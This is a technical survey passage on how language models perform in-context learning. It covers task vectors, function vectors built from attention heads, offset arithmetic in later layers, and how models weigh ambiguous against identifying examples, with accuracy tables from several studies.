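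On the news-topic task, accuracy was 42% after fine-tuning on eight examples and only 69% after 512. Skianis and Likas had much more success training Qwen2.5-0.5B on just 16 word pairs. Very little data can therefore be enough to fine-tune a model to apply a word relation it already knows. This makes the stronger version of the gradient-descent account more plausible for word tasks than Shen and colleagues' results suggest.

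The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts can also agree, because Bayes' rule specifies what a model should predict and gradient descent is a procedure for computing a prediction. In linear regression, for example, enough steps of gradient descent lead to the least-squares solution, which is also the Bayesian estimate if the prior favours no particular values and the noise is normally distributed.

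Shuffling the outputs among the example pairs may help to distinguish Bayesian inference from ordinary supervised learning. The Stanford AI Lab argues that random outputs would ruin supervised learning but remove only one source of a Bayesian learner's evidence about the task. GPT-J's gain from shuffled pairs fits the Bayesian account well, but it isn't decisive, because fine-tuning on shuffled capitals might also raise accuracy by teaching a model to answer with a city. A better test would be to fine-tune a model on shuffled antonyms, where the kind of answer reveals less, and compare it with the same model given those pairs in a prompt.

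## The internal vector that carries the inferred task

A model's internal state after three country-capital pairs must differ from its state after three country-currency pairs, whether it infers the task by Bayesian updating or by something like gradient descent. In 2023, two groups independently located part of this difference in the residual stream at the last token. Both groups then copied that part into the model's internal state as it processed prompts with no examples, and the model often did the task.

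### Moving the state at the last arrow

Hendel and colleagues write their division of the model's computation into inferring a rule and applying it as

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

T([S, x]) is the model's output for the examples S followed by the query x. A function A turns the examples into a vector θ, and a second function f applies θ to the query without using the examples again. The proposed θ, called the task vector, is the state at the final arrow after the first L layers. The layers after L act as f.

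An ordinary few-shot prompt can't test this idea, because the final arrow comes after the query. The arrow's state could already contain the answer, and the later layers could still draw on the examples. Hendel and colleagues avoided both problems by using two prompts:

1. They gave the model the examples with a dummy query. If the examples paired fruits with their colours and the real query was "Corn", the dummy could be "Plum".
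2. They saved the state at the final arrow after layer L.
3. They gave the model a second prompt, which held only the real query and an arrow.
4. At layer L, they replaced the arrow's state with the saved one and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The researchers tested different layers on separate development data and kept the best one, which was an intermediate layer in every model. Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of their few-shot accuracy with the saved state, while accuracy without it was only 10–20%. The table lists accuracy with the saved state, then accuracy with real examples.

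| Model | Antonyms | Capitals | Past tenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.68 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.96 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.94 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 1.00 |

GPT-J already got many antonyms right with neither examples nor a saved state, which inflates the antonym scores. The saved state produced 71% of the improvement that examples did on antonyms, and 79% on past tenses. Results on the other tasks were uneven. GPT-J converted capital letters to lower case perfectly with examples but only 46% of the time with the saved state. It named the next letter of the alphabet more often with the saved state (100%) than with examples (86%).

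A task vector should depend on the task more than on the particular examples. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, varying the examples and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks.

They also tested what happens when the vector conflicts with the examples. The prompt contained examples of the past tense, such as "go → went", but at the final arrow they substituted a task vector from prompts about the "-ing" form. The model then gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With the same kind of examples and no substitution, it gave the past tense 96% of the time. In two similar conflicts between other tasks, the model followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

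The conflict slightly favored the replacement state, because replacing the arrow's state erases whatever the arrow had gathered from the past-tense examples up to layer L. Only the later layers could bring that information back, and they evidently did so very little. So by layer L, the model had already taken most of what it would use from the examples.

### From a whole state to a few attention heads

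The state at the last token reflects the prompt's format and the query as well as the task. Todd and colleagues first tried to average out the format and query by taking the mean state over many antonym prompts. They added this mean to the state in a prompt with no examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time, but the same method averaged only 9.5% across six tasks. Hendel and colleagues may have done so much better with GPT-J partly because they replaced the state instead of adding to it, which mixes two complete states.

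Todd and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that bring task information to the last token. Their method has five steps.

**1. Average each head's output.** For a task t, they ran the model on a set P_t of 100 correctly paired ten-shot prompts. For head j in layer ℓ, the mean output at the last token is

ā_ℓj(t) = (1/|P_t|) Σ a_ℓj(p), summed over the prompts p in P_t

**2. Put that average into a shuffled-pair prompt.** Todd and colleagues illustrate this with "bright: fragile, lost: narrow, fast:", where the right answer is "slow" but the pairs give no hint of antonyms. They replaced one head's output with its antonym average and measured how much the probability of the right answer y rose. For a shuffled prompt p̃, this causal indirect effect is

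CIE(a_ℓj | p̃) = P(y | p̃, with a_ℓj replaced by ā_ℓj(t)) − P(y | p̃)

If the probability of "slow" rose from 0.10 to 0.15, for instance, the effect would be 0.05.

**3. Rank the heads.** Averaging this effect over the tasks in a set 𝒯, and over the shuffled prompts P̃_t for each task, gives the average indirect effect:

AIE(a_ℓj) = (1/|𝒯|) Σ_t (1/|P̃_t|) Σ_p̃ CIE(a_ℓj | p̃)

**4. Add up the top heads.** If 𝒜 is the set of heads with the largest average effects, the function vector for task t is

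v_t = Σ ā_ℓj(t), summed over the heads in 𝒜

**5. Inject the vector.** They added it to the state at the last token of a new prompt, usually about a third of the way through the network:

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + v_t

For GPT-J, the ranking used 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each. Even the strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05 on average, so no single head carries the task. The researchers used the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and the top 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2. These heads attend mostly to the outputs of the examples. Because the ranking requires known right answers, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) calls it a supervised search.

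The heads in 𝒜 come from different layers, but Todd and colleagues added their combined output at a single layer. This is possible because every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream. As a check, they also added each head's average output at its own layer. That worked about equally well on most tasks, but worse on translation into French and better on past tenses.

### What the vector does in new prompts

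Todd and colleagues' function vectors raised average zero-shot accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2, counting only queries that the models could answer when given ten examples. On 34 other tasks, accuracy with the vector averaged 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in the Llama 2 model.

GPT-J's scores varied widely by task: 83.2% on capitals, 70.5% on capitalising words, 48.2% on antonyms, 47.0% on plurals, 44.7% on translation into French and 19.7% on past tenses. The past-tense score is surprising because Hendel and colleagues got 76% of past tenses right with the same model, using a saved state.

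The vector for past tenses did much better in ordinary sentences, so its low score probably has more to do with the test than with the vector's contents. In the sentence tests, Todd and colleagues added the vector at the end of an unfinished sentence and again at each token that GPT-J generated. They counted an answer if it appeared within five tokens, or within ten for capitals, which is more generous than checking only the next token.

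| Unfinished sentence | Vector | Without vector | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | Antonyms | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | Antonyms | 2.4% | 52.7% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | Past tenses | 0.1% | 67.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | Past tenses | 0.7% | 16.1% |
| If you ever travel to x, you have to visit | Capitals | 23.2% | 70.4% |
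| A couple of years ago I visited x, and | Capitals | 3.9% | 56.7% |

The sentence about synonyms is the hardest test here, because its wording calls for a synonym while the vector produces antonyms. With the vector, GPT-J wrote that "injure" can be understood as a synonym for "heal". The French vector came from prompts whose examples were single words, but with it GPT-J occasionally translated the query and then wrote the rest of the sentence in French too.

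### Why an antonym vector can't be a simple offset

Adding a fixed vector to get from one word to another is an old idea. In word2vec, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen". A function vector might be the same kind of offset, a fixed step that leads from any word to its partner. Todd and colleagues use antonyms to argue that it is not:

1. Suppose that adding one fixed vector v turns any word into its antonym. If w is the vector for "big" and w′ is the vector for "small", then w + v = w′.
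2. Antonyms run both ways, so the same v must also turn "small" into "big": w′ + v = w.
3. Substituting w + v for w′ in the second equation gives w + 2v = w, so v = 0.
4. If v = 0, then w = w′, and "big" and "small" have the same vector. But they are different words with different vectors, so no such v exists.

The argument also holds if the sum only has to land closer to the right word than to the starting word. To get from "big" to "small", v must point towards "small", and to get from "small" to "big" it must point the other way. The argument can fail if the starting word is not allowed as an answer, because antonyms often have similar vectors and even an offset of zero could then lead to the right word.

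The argument shows only that a model cannot turn each word of an antonym pair into the other by adding the same vector to both and reading off the result. It does not rule out other simple operations. Suppose "big" is s + d and "small" is s − d, where s is what the two words share and d is what sets them apart. Reversing the sign of d turns each word into the other, and this operation is linear even though it doesn't add a fixed vector.

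Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give a reason to take the sign reversal seriously in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They argue that an injected task vector acts like a single example, which would limit the model to a rank-one matrix, a simple type of linear map. They prove that such a matrix can take x to y and y back to x only if y = x or y = −x. If so, one vector should fail on most two-way mappings but could still handle antonyms if they behave like y = −x. In their tests on LLaMA-7B, a task vector gave 73% accuracy on antonyms, against 83% with ten examples.

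The 73% score also helps with a gap in the original argument, where the contradiction arises only if the vector works in both directions for the same pair. GPT-J's 48.2% could in principle come from getting only one direction of each pair right, for example by always moving from positive words to negative ones. A score of 73% is harder to explain this way.

Todd and colleagues added the function vector to the last token's state, not to the word itself, and more than half of the network's layers then processed the result. The antonym argument therefore shows that the later layers must combine the added vector with the query in a way that depends on the word, but not that injection is anything other than addition.

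The capital and past-tense tasks go in only one direction, so the argument doesn't apply to them. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* reports that offsets work fairly well for capitals in Llama 2 7B. Calculations such as Athens − Greece + China gave the right word 47% of the time with the model's raw states. Accuracy rose to 80%, about as high as with five examples in a prompt, when the states were first transformed using the weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings. However, the answer only had to be the closest word on the task's own list, which is easier than picking it from the model's whole vocabulary.

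Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, tested a looser formula:

a = αq + βs + γ

In the formula, a, q and s are the states for an answer, its query and the separator between them, measured along one direction at a time. Since α can be negative, the formula allows a sign reversal as well as an offset. In GPT-J, the best three directions gave an average fit of 0.97 for antonyms and 0.98 for capitals, where 1 is perfect. Shuffling the answers reduced the fit to 0.01.

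This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each prompt had five pairs, and a direction that merely tracked a pair's position in the prompt would also fit well until the answers were shuffled. Lee and Vijayan found that disturbing the best three directions changed GPT-J's answer on 99% of capitals prompts, while an equally large disturbance along the worst three changed it on 1%. This shows that the directions affect the answer, but not that the model computes the answer by this formula.

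### More than a list of likely answers

A function vector could also work by making a whole class of words more likely. When Todd and colleagues converted GPT-J's vectors directly into next-token probabilities, the top words for capitals were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". For past tenses, they included "received" and "changed". For antonyms, the top words were loosely connected with reversal, such as "counterpart", "negate" and "destroy".

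To test whether these words were enough, the researchers optimised new vectors to match the original's token probabilities, one for the top 100 tokens and another for the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. The table compares accuracy on prompts with no examples.

| Task | Original vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
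| Past tenses | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Capitalising | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Matching the top 100 tokens had very little effect on most tasks. It worked best for capitals, where making city names more likely in general is often enough, as the experiments with shuffled pairs also suggest. It failed almost completely for antonyms, so the antonym vector must contain information beyond its top 100 tokens.

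The results for the full vocabulary are harder to interpret. GPT-J's states have only 4,096 numbers, so a perfect match on 50,000 probabilities would nearly determine the vector's direction, though not its length. The new vectors may have done worse because the match was slightly off or the length was wrong, rather than because the original held information that doesn't affect the vocabulary probabilities. The scores for capitals also varied a lot between runs, which may be why matching more tokens seems to have lowered them.

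Todd and colleagues found more direct evidence by checking which words became more likely after injection. With "Syria" as the query, the capitals vector raised the log-probability of "Damascus" by 4.9 and that of "London" by only 2.2, although "London" was among the vector's own top words. With "static", the antonym vector most boosted words such as "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic". A fixed list of words couldn't produce effects that suit each query so well.

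A task vector can work even when few of the words decoded from it relate to the task. Hendel and colleagues also converted their task vectors for capitals into words. LLaMA 13B's vector gave "capital" and "cities", neither of which had appeared in the prompt. Pythia 12B's vector gave mostly "the", "in" and single letters, yet it raised accuracy on capitals from 19% to 58%.

The vector's effect also depends on the layer where researchers inject it. In Todd and colleagues' tests, function vectors worked best in the early and middle layers, and their effect fell to almost nothing about two-thirds of the way through the network. Wang and colleagues, who extracted a vector from each prompt instead of averaging over many, describe the same pattern, with a peak about a third of the way through.

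The drop near the end suggests that the middle layers have to process the vector before it has any effect. If the vector only pushed the output towards the right words, it should work just as well in late layers, because the residual stream would carry it to the output unchanged. Part of the drop could also be due to the vector's relative size. States tend to grow larger as each layer adds its output, so a vector of fixed size may have less influence later on.

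### Word arithmetic in the later layers

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something much closer to an offset, but in a different part of the network. They studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and converted the state at the last token into words after each layer. When they prompted the model for the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" at layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on.

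The change came from the multilayer perceptron in layer 19. Merullo and colleagues saved the vector it added and tested it on prompts that did not involve capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. Normally GPT-2 would continue the pattern with "China". When they replaced the perceptrons' outputs in the last few layers with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the most likely next word.

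Results over whole lists were more modest. For capitals, the right city rose on average from about tenth place to third and came first 21.3% of the time. A vector saved from a past-tense prompt raised the right verb to about third place for both regular and irregular verbs, but the right verb came first only 7.8% of the time. In GPT-J, the same procedure worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses.

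The mechanism also seems limited to one-to-one relations. When several inputs share an output, as when many people have the same nationality, the model showed no stage where the input word ranked first before the answer replaced it. Adjectives and their "un-" forms, such as "able" and "unable", did show this stage. They are opposites, but the task only adds the prefix, so a fixed offset involves no contradiction.

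Function vectors and these late offsets may be two stages of one process. Attention heads in the early and middle layers would bring information about the task to the last token, and later perceptrons would then turn "Poland" into "Warsaw". The order of the layers is consistent with this, as is another finding by Merullo and colleagues, that removing the later perceptrons did far more damage when the model had to recall the answer than when the answer was already in the prompt. But neither group tested whether injecting a function vector causes the perceptrons to add the right offset. Even if it does, antonyms would need a different second stage.

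### Combining function vectors

If function vectors represent tasks, adding and subtracting them might produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted one vector for copying the first item, one for copying the last item and one for giving the capital of the first item. They then calculated

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

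The new vector should make the model answer "Paris", although none of the prompts used to calculate it asked for the capital of the last country. The researchers did the same for other word tasks. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy with ten examples, then with a vector extracted from prompts for the full task, then with the calculated vector. Unlike the earlier scores, these include queries that the model got wrong when given examples.

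| Task | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym of last item | 0.25 / 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Capital of last item | 0.32 / 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.73 / 0.37 | 0.81 / 0.91 / 0.94 |
| Past tense of last item | 0.89 / 0.18 / 0.29 | 0.96 / 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.94 |

On capitals, GPT-J did almost twice as well with the calculated vector as with ten examples. It could evidently pick out the last country and name its capital, but the examples often failed to make it do so.

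Performance did not improve consistently with model size. Llama 2 13B, the middle-sized model, did much worse on capitals with the calculated vector than with examples, and it did very poorly on past tenses with either vector. In all these combinations, one part selects an item from the list and the other transforms it. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may work because these parts rely on separate mechanisms. If so, we can infer little from these successes about chaining two word relations, such as finding the next country in the alphabet and then its capital.

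### What injection leaves open

Injection is stronger evidence than using a classifier to identify the task from a model's states, because injection changes what the model does. It shows that a vector can be enough to start the task, but not that the model depends on the same vector when it has examples. The conflict test by Hendel and colleagues comes closest to showing this dependence, though they acknowledge that they can't explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

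Removing the heads is another way to test dependence, but *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. The experiments used three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt had four pairs of digits, and each pair was given the label A or B by a hidden rule such as "A if the sum is more than 7". Some of the heads that responded to the labels supported the right answer ("writers"), and others worked against it ("cancellers").

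In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the writers reduced the correct label's lead in log-probability by 0.25, and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29. Removing both groups left the lead almost unchanged, so a researcher who removed them all at once could easily conclude that none of them mattered. Removing only the cancellers improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

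A head's role can also change with the task. One group of cancellers that Wang tested on word tasks supported the right answer on antonyms but still worked against it on capitals. Todd and colleagues ranked heads by their average effect over many tasks, which can hide a head that helps with one task and hurts another.

Even a vector that the model depends on might not represent the rule the researcher has in mind. When the query was "South Africa", the capitals vector gave its largest boosts to the opening tokens of Pretoria, Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley. The log-probability rose by 4.7 for Pretoria, one of the country's three capitals, and by 4.2 for Johannesburg, its largest city. The vector may represent something closer to "a major city in this country" than to "capital of". The score of 83.2% is consistent with both readings. A better test would be to inject the vector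 only for countries whose capitals aren't their largest cities, such as Canada, Australia and Turkey.

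## How separate examples are combined, and what ambiguity does

In the prompt "cut → cut, put → put, jump →", both pairs fit the past tense and copying equally well, so they give no reason to prefer "jumped" to "jump". A third pair, "walk → walked", rules out copying, which would have produced "walk". An example like this, which fits only one of the candidate rules, is an identifying example.

Under Bayes' rule, a pair that is equally probable under both rules leaves their odds unchanged, so one identifying example should decide between them, however many ambiguous ones accompany it. In a simple average, the ambiguous pairs would dilute that example. Suppose each pair contributes one point, split equally between the rules it fits. "Walk → walked" adds a full point to the past tense, but "cut" and "put" each add half a point to copying, which gives copying a third of the total. With a hundred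 ambiguous pairs, copying would have almost half. Attention heads compute weighted averages, so it isn't obvious how a transformer avoids this dilution.

If no example identifies the rule, the model's prior preference determines which rule it follows. Yang and colleagues tested this with lists of two numbers. The examples "[2, 5] → 2, [4, 3] → 4" fit both "give the first number" and "give the even number". After prompts like this, the model never chose the even number when it came second. When the examples included pairs such as "[3, 4] → 4", it chose the even number 94% of the time. The researchers count the 0% result as a failure caused by ambiguity, but "give the first number" was a valid reading of those examples. The ambiguous prompts also weakened the output of the heads that represent the even-number task and activated the heads for the first-number task.

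### Two steps in Gemma-2 2B

Bakalova and colleagues traced how information from separate examples reaches the end of the prompt in Gemma-2 2B, and they describe two steps. In the first, which they call contextualisation, the lower half of the network builds a representation of each example that also draws on earlier examples. In the second, aggregation, attention heads in the middle and upper layers gather these representations at the last token. Most of the heads that make up the function vector take part in aggregation.

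Their method relies on how attention works. Each position has a key and a value, and a position that draws on it has a query vector (separate from the prompt's query). How closely the query vector matches a position's key determines how much attention that position gets, and the value is the information the head passes on.

To cut the link from one position to another, the researchers ran a second prompt with random words in place of all the inputs and outputs. They then replaced the first position's keys and values with those from the random prompt, but only where the second position attended to the first. They did this in every layer and head at once. By cutting all but a few links, they could test whether those few were enough for the task.

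The simplest version, which we can call the gathering-only circuit, keeps the links from each example's input to its output, from each output to the last token, and from the query to the last token. Each example's representation therefore forms without information from the others. The table shows accuracy with ten examples for the full model, the gathering-only circuit, and the same circuit with added links between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring outputs.

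| Task | Full model | Gathering only | With links between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tenses | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Capitals | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Capitalising | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Gathering alone is almost enough for past tenses but fails on more than half of the capitals. The links between inputs help most on capitals. Adding only these links raised accuracy to 0.81, while adding only the links between outputs raised it to 0.61.

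The links between inputs carry the information that the inputs are countries. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced this information with information about other countries, accuracy hardly changed. When they used random words instead, accuracy fell and the model often copied the query. The information helps the model represent both the examples and the query. With a single example, linking its country to the query raised accuracy from 0.23 to 0.46, even though there were no other examples to contextualise. Surrounding names may help the model interpret a name like "Georgia", which could be a country or a US state, but too few countries have such names to explain the whole effect.

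Cutting a link in this way also feeds the model misleading signals from a list of unrelated words, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. The effect on capitals is smaller in larger models. In the models with 9 and 27 billion weights, the gathering-only circuit scored 0.78 and 0.80 on capitals, about ten points below the full models. But on capitalising it scored only 0.16 and 0.34, while both full models scored 1.00.

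Bakalova and colleagues also tested what information the last token takes from the examples. Replacing that information with information from other correct pairs did not hurt performance, so the particular words don't matter at this step. When the replacement came from mismatched pairs, such as France with London, the model failed on every task except athletes and sports. On capitals, it often still named a city, but the wrong one. Shuffled capitals may therefore help the model less than the narrow range of possible answers suggests.

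They also replaced the keys or the last token's query vector with those from another prompt for the same task. This changed accuracy by no more than four points on any of the five tasks. If the heads gave more weight to examples that resembled the query, as in the simple gradient-descent formula, these replacements should have had a larger effect.

### How one example overrides several others

Bakalova and colleagues use past-tense prompts with ambiguous verbs to test whether the model can avoid dilution. The table compares the full model with the gathering-only circuit.

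| Ordinary verbs | Ambiguous verbs | Full model | Gathering only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

The clearest comparison is between the first and last rows, which both have three ordinary verbs. Adding seven ambiguous verbs barely affected the full model but reduced the gathering-only circuit's score from 0.84 to 0.56. Most of the circuit's wrong answers were copies of the query, as expected from dilution.

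Scores are low with one ordinary verb and two ambiguous ones because there is too little evidence, not because the ambiguous verbs dilute it. Neither the full model nor the gathering-only circuit did better with the ordinary verb alone, where the circuit scored 0.27.

With seven ambiguous verbs, adding the links between neighbouring examples raised the circuit's accuracy only from 0.56 to 0.68. To reach 0.90, the researchers also had to add links that pass through the separators between words. Those links had made little difference on the standard tasks.

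Links between examples could help in two ways. An ambiguous example, "cut → cut", could take on information from "walk → walked" and come to represent the past tense. Or "walk → walked" could change in response to the ambiguous examples, so that it overrides them. To find out which happens, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information the last token receives from one type of example with information from a prompt containing only ambiguous verbs or only ordinary ones. Without replacement, accuracy in this test was 0.90.

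| Examples whose information they replaced | From an all-ambiguous prompt | From an all-ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ambiguous verbs | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| The three ordinary verbs | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Replacing the ambiguous examples did no harm, so they don't need to take on information about the past tense. The most informative result is the 0.46, where the replacements came from ordinary verbs that the model had processed without any ambiguous verbs nearby. Although ordinary verbs identify the past tense, these replacements were much less effective at overriding the ambiguous examples. The presence of "cut → cut" evidently changes how the model represents "walk → walked".

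This experiment replaced keys and values together, so it can't show whether the ordinary verbs prevail because they attract more attention or because they pass on different information.

### A weighted sum of examples

Wang and colleagues separated these two possibilities using the function vector of a single prompt. They first looked at how much each example contributes to it. For each example in turn, they let the last token attend only to that example and the query, and recorded the resulting function vector. They then checked whether a weighted sum of these vectors could reproduce the vector from the whole prompt:

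v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n

Here v is the whole prompt's function vector, vᵢ is the vector from example i alone, and wᵢ is a weight that depends on the example's position. The weights were the same for every prompt in a batch, so the researchers could not adjust them to fit each prompt.

The weighted sum closely matched the real vector. With three or five examples, their average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was at least 0.925 on all ten tasks. The sum also explained at least 87.5% of the variation in the real vectors. In their slides, Wang and colleagues report that injecting the sum into a prompt without examples gave at least 97% of the real vector's accuracy.

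Masking all the other examples could have changed the attention weights in complicated ways, because the weights depend on the whole prompt. One might still expect this result, since a single head's output is already a weighted average of values. A bigger reason for caution is that example vectors from other prompts for the same task also did fairly well, with a similarity that was often 0.80 to 0.85. Much of the match therefore comes from what all examples of a task have in common. In a smaller test with 20 examples, the similarity ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 and the sum gave between 82% and 112% of the real vector's accuracy.

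The table shows how ambiguity affects the weights in five-example past-tense prompts where only the second and fourth verbs were ordinary. The first row comes from a version of the model in which the examples could not exchange information.

| Version of the model | 1st | 2nd (ordinary) | 3rd | 4th (ordinary) | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
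| Intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The two ordinary verbs had 77% of the total weight in the intact model and 46% in the isolated version, where later examples mostly had larger weights. The fourth position is better evidence of the effect of ambiguity than the second, because the second example also had the largest weight in most of the tasks without ambiguity. The fourth had a weight of only 0.28 when all five verbs were ordinary.

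### Attention or content?

Attention shifted in the same direction. In prompts with ten verbs, three of them ordinary, the function-vector heads gave the ordinary verbs 32% of their attention when the examples were isolated and 61% in the intact model. Going by the figures in the slides, an ordinary verb received about 1.4 times as much attention as an ambiguous one when the examples were isolated, and about four times as much in the intact model.

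Examples that identify the rule attract somewhat more attention even before the model compares them with others, because of their keys. When Wang and colleagues gave ambiguous examples the keys of identifying ones, or the reverse, the preference disappeared and position mostly determined attention again.

To measure how much attention matters compared with content, they took the query vectors and keys from either the intact model or the isolated version, and did the same separately for the values. This gives four combinations. Let F(a, b) be the accuracy after injecting the resulting function vector, where a is 1 if the query vectors and keys come from the intact model and 0 if they don't, and b is the same for the values. The contribution of attention is then

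½[F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½[F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)]

This averages two gains from better-directed attention, one measured with the old values and one with the new. In an invented example, accuracy is 0.30 with everything from the isolated version, 0.45 with only attention from the intact model, 0.35 with only the values, and 0.52 with both. Attention then contributes 0.16, the average of 0.15 and 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.06 for the values, and the two contributions add up to the full gain of 0.22.

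The researchers did this for six Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion weights, using five ambiguous tasks, three prompt lengths and two orders of examples, for a total of 180 settings. Attention contributed at least five percentage points in 146 settings, and the values did so in 56. The values reached this threshold in only three of the settings where attention did not. Changes to the values sometimes lowered accuracy. On the five tasks without ambiguity, neither contribution reached five points in 48 of 90 settings.

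The 0.46 in Bakalova and colleagues' swap test probably arises because "walk → walked" gets a key that attracts more of the last token's attention when it appears near ambiguous verbs. This is consistent with their finding that swapping keys made no difference on ordinary tasks, where every example identifies the rule about equally well and attending more to one would help little.

The last token's query vector also matters. To test whether it depends more on the examples or on the prompt's query, Wang and colleagues replaced each in turn when computing it. In one ambiguous case, injection accuracy fell from 0.52 to 0.39 when they replaced the query and to 0.19 when they replaced the examples. Replacing the query mainly reduced the total attention to the examples, while replacing the examples changed which of them the model attended to more. Capitalising was the only task where the query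 had more influence on that selection.

### How much evidence an example contains

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, from October 2026, puts ambiguity into a formula. It considers a task that pretraining covered and proves that, with enough examples,

error ≤ βe^(−αN) + ε

The error is the difference between the model's probability for an answer and the correct probability. N is the number of examples, and α depends on how well an average example separates the right task from its closest alternative. Ambiguous examples lower α, so the error shrinks more slowly. β covers the prior and other fixed effects, and ε is the difference between the real model and an ideal Bayesian predictor. The theorem doesn't show that ε is small, so how well it describes a real model has to be tested by experiment.

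The paper focuses mainly on prompts with unfamiliar instructions. It argues that a misleading instruction does a fixed amount of harm if it stays the same throughout, so enough examples can outweigh it. If each example has a different misleading instruction, the harm can grow as fast as the evidence. In a test with a Qwen model, every example used "×" between numbers but gave their sum. The model's confidence in the correct digits became steadier as the examples accumulated, but it stayed erratic when the symbol kept changing. In this theory, a task that pretraining didn't cover has a prior of zero, and no number of examples can change that. The model would have to carry it out as a series of tasks that pretraining did cover.

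The table gives the paper's accuracy figures for real prompts with ambiguous and identifying examples, in that order.

| Task and model | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to sport, 30B | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.16 / 0.56 |
| Country to sport, 235B | 0.27 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.60 |
| Company to person, 30B | 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.99 |
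| Company to person, 235B | 0.71 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.93 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

On sports, identifying examples helped more as their number grew, while ambiguous ones barely helped. On companies and people, the gap between the two kinds stayed at about 17 to 23 points, and the larger model did worse with eight identifying examples than with two, which the theory doesn't predict. Each kind of example came from a single pool of ten pairs, so the identifying sports may have helped more because they were more like the answers in the test.

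A second experiment avoids this problem by using arithmetic in which the evidence is known exactly. The task is to add, subtract or multiply two numbers modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three rules, so it gives no evidence about which rule is in use. An identifying example typically multiplies the odds of the right rule against a rival by about 220. Small transformers trained on this task had an error rate of 18% with four identifying examples, and 29% with sixteen examples of which about four were identifying. By a rough calculation, random variation in the number of identifying examples explains only about a third of the increase. These transformers seem to show some dilution, which Gemma-2 2B largely avoided with verbs.

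### A representation rebuilt for each answer

Li and colleagues found that the states they could transfer to a new prompt formed mainly just before an answer. The model's usable representation of the task therefore appears before one answer, fades, and forms again before the next, rather than persisting as a running estimate that is updated after every example.

On 12 of 14 tasks, internal states from prompts with more examples produced higher accuracy when the researchers copied them into a prompt without examples. The two exceptions were counting colours and counting fruits in a list, where states copied from Gemma 3 prompts with 32 examples gave less than half the accuracy the model reached with the examples in its prompt. Counting may depend on information spread over several positions or layers, which copying one state at one layer would miss.

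The improvement also varied between models. In Gemma 3, states from different prompts for the same task generally became more alike as the number of examples grew, but in some Qwen3 models they became more varied.

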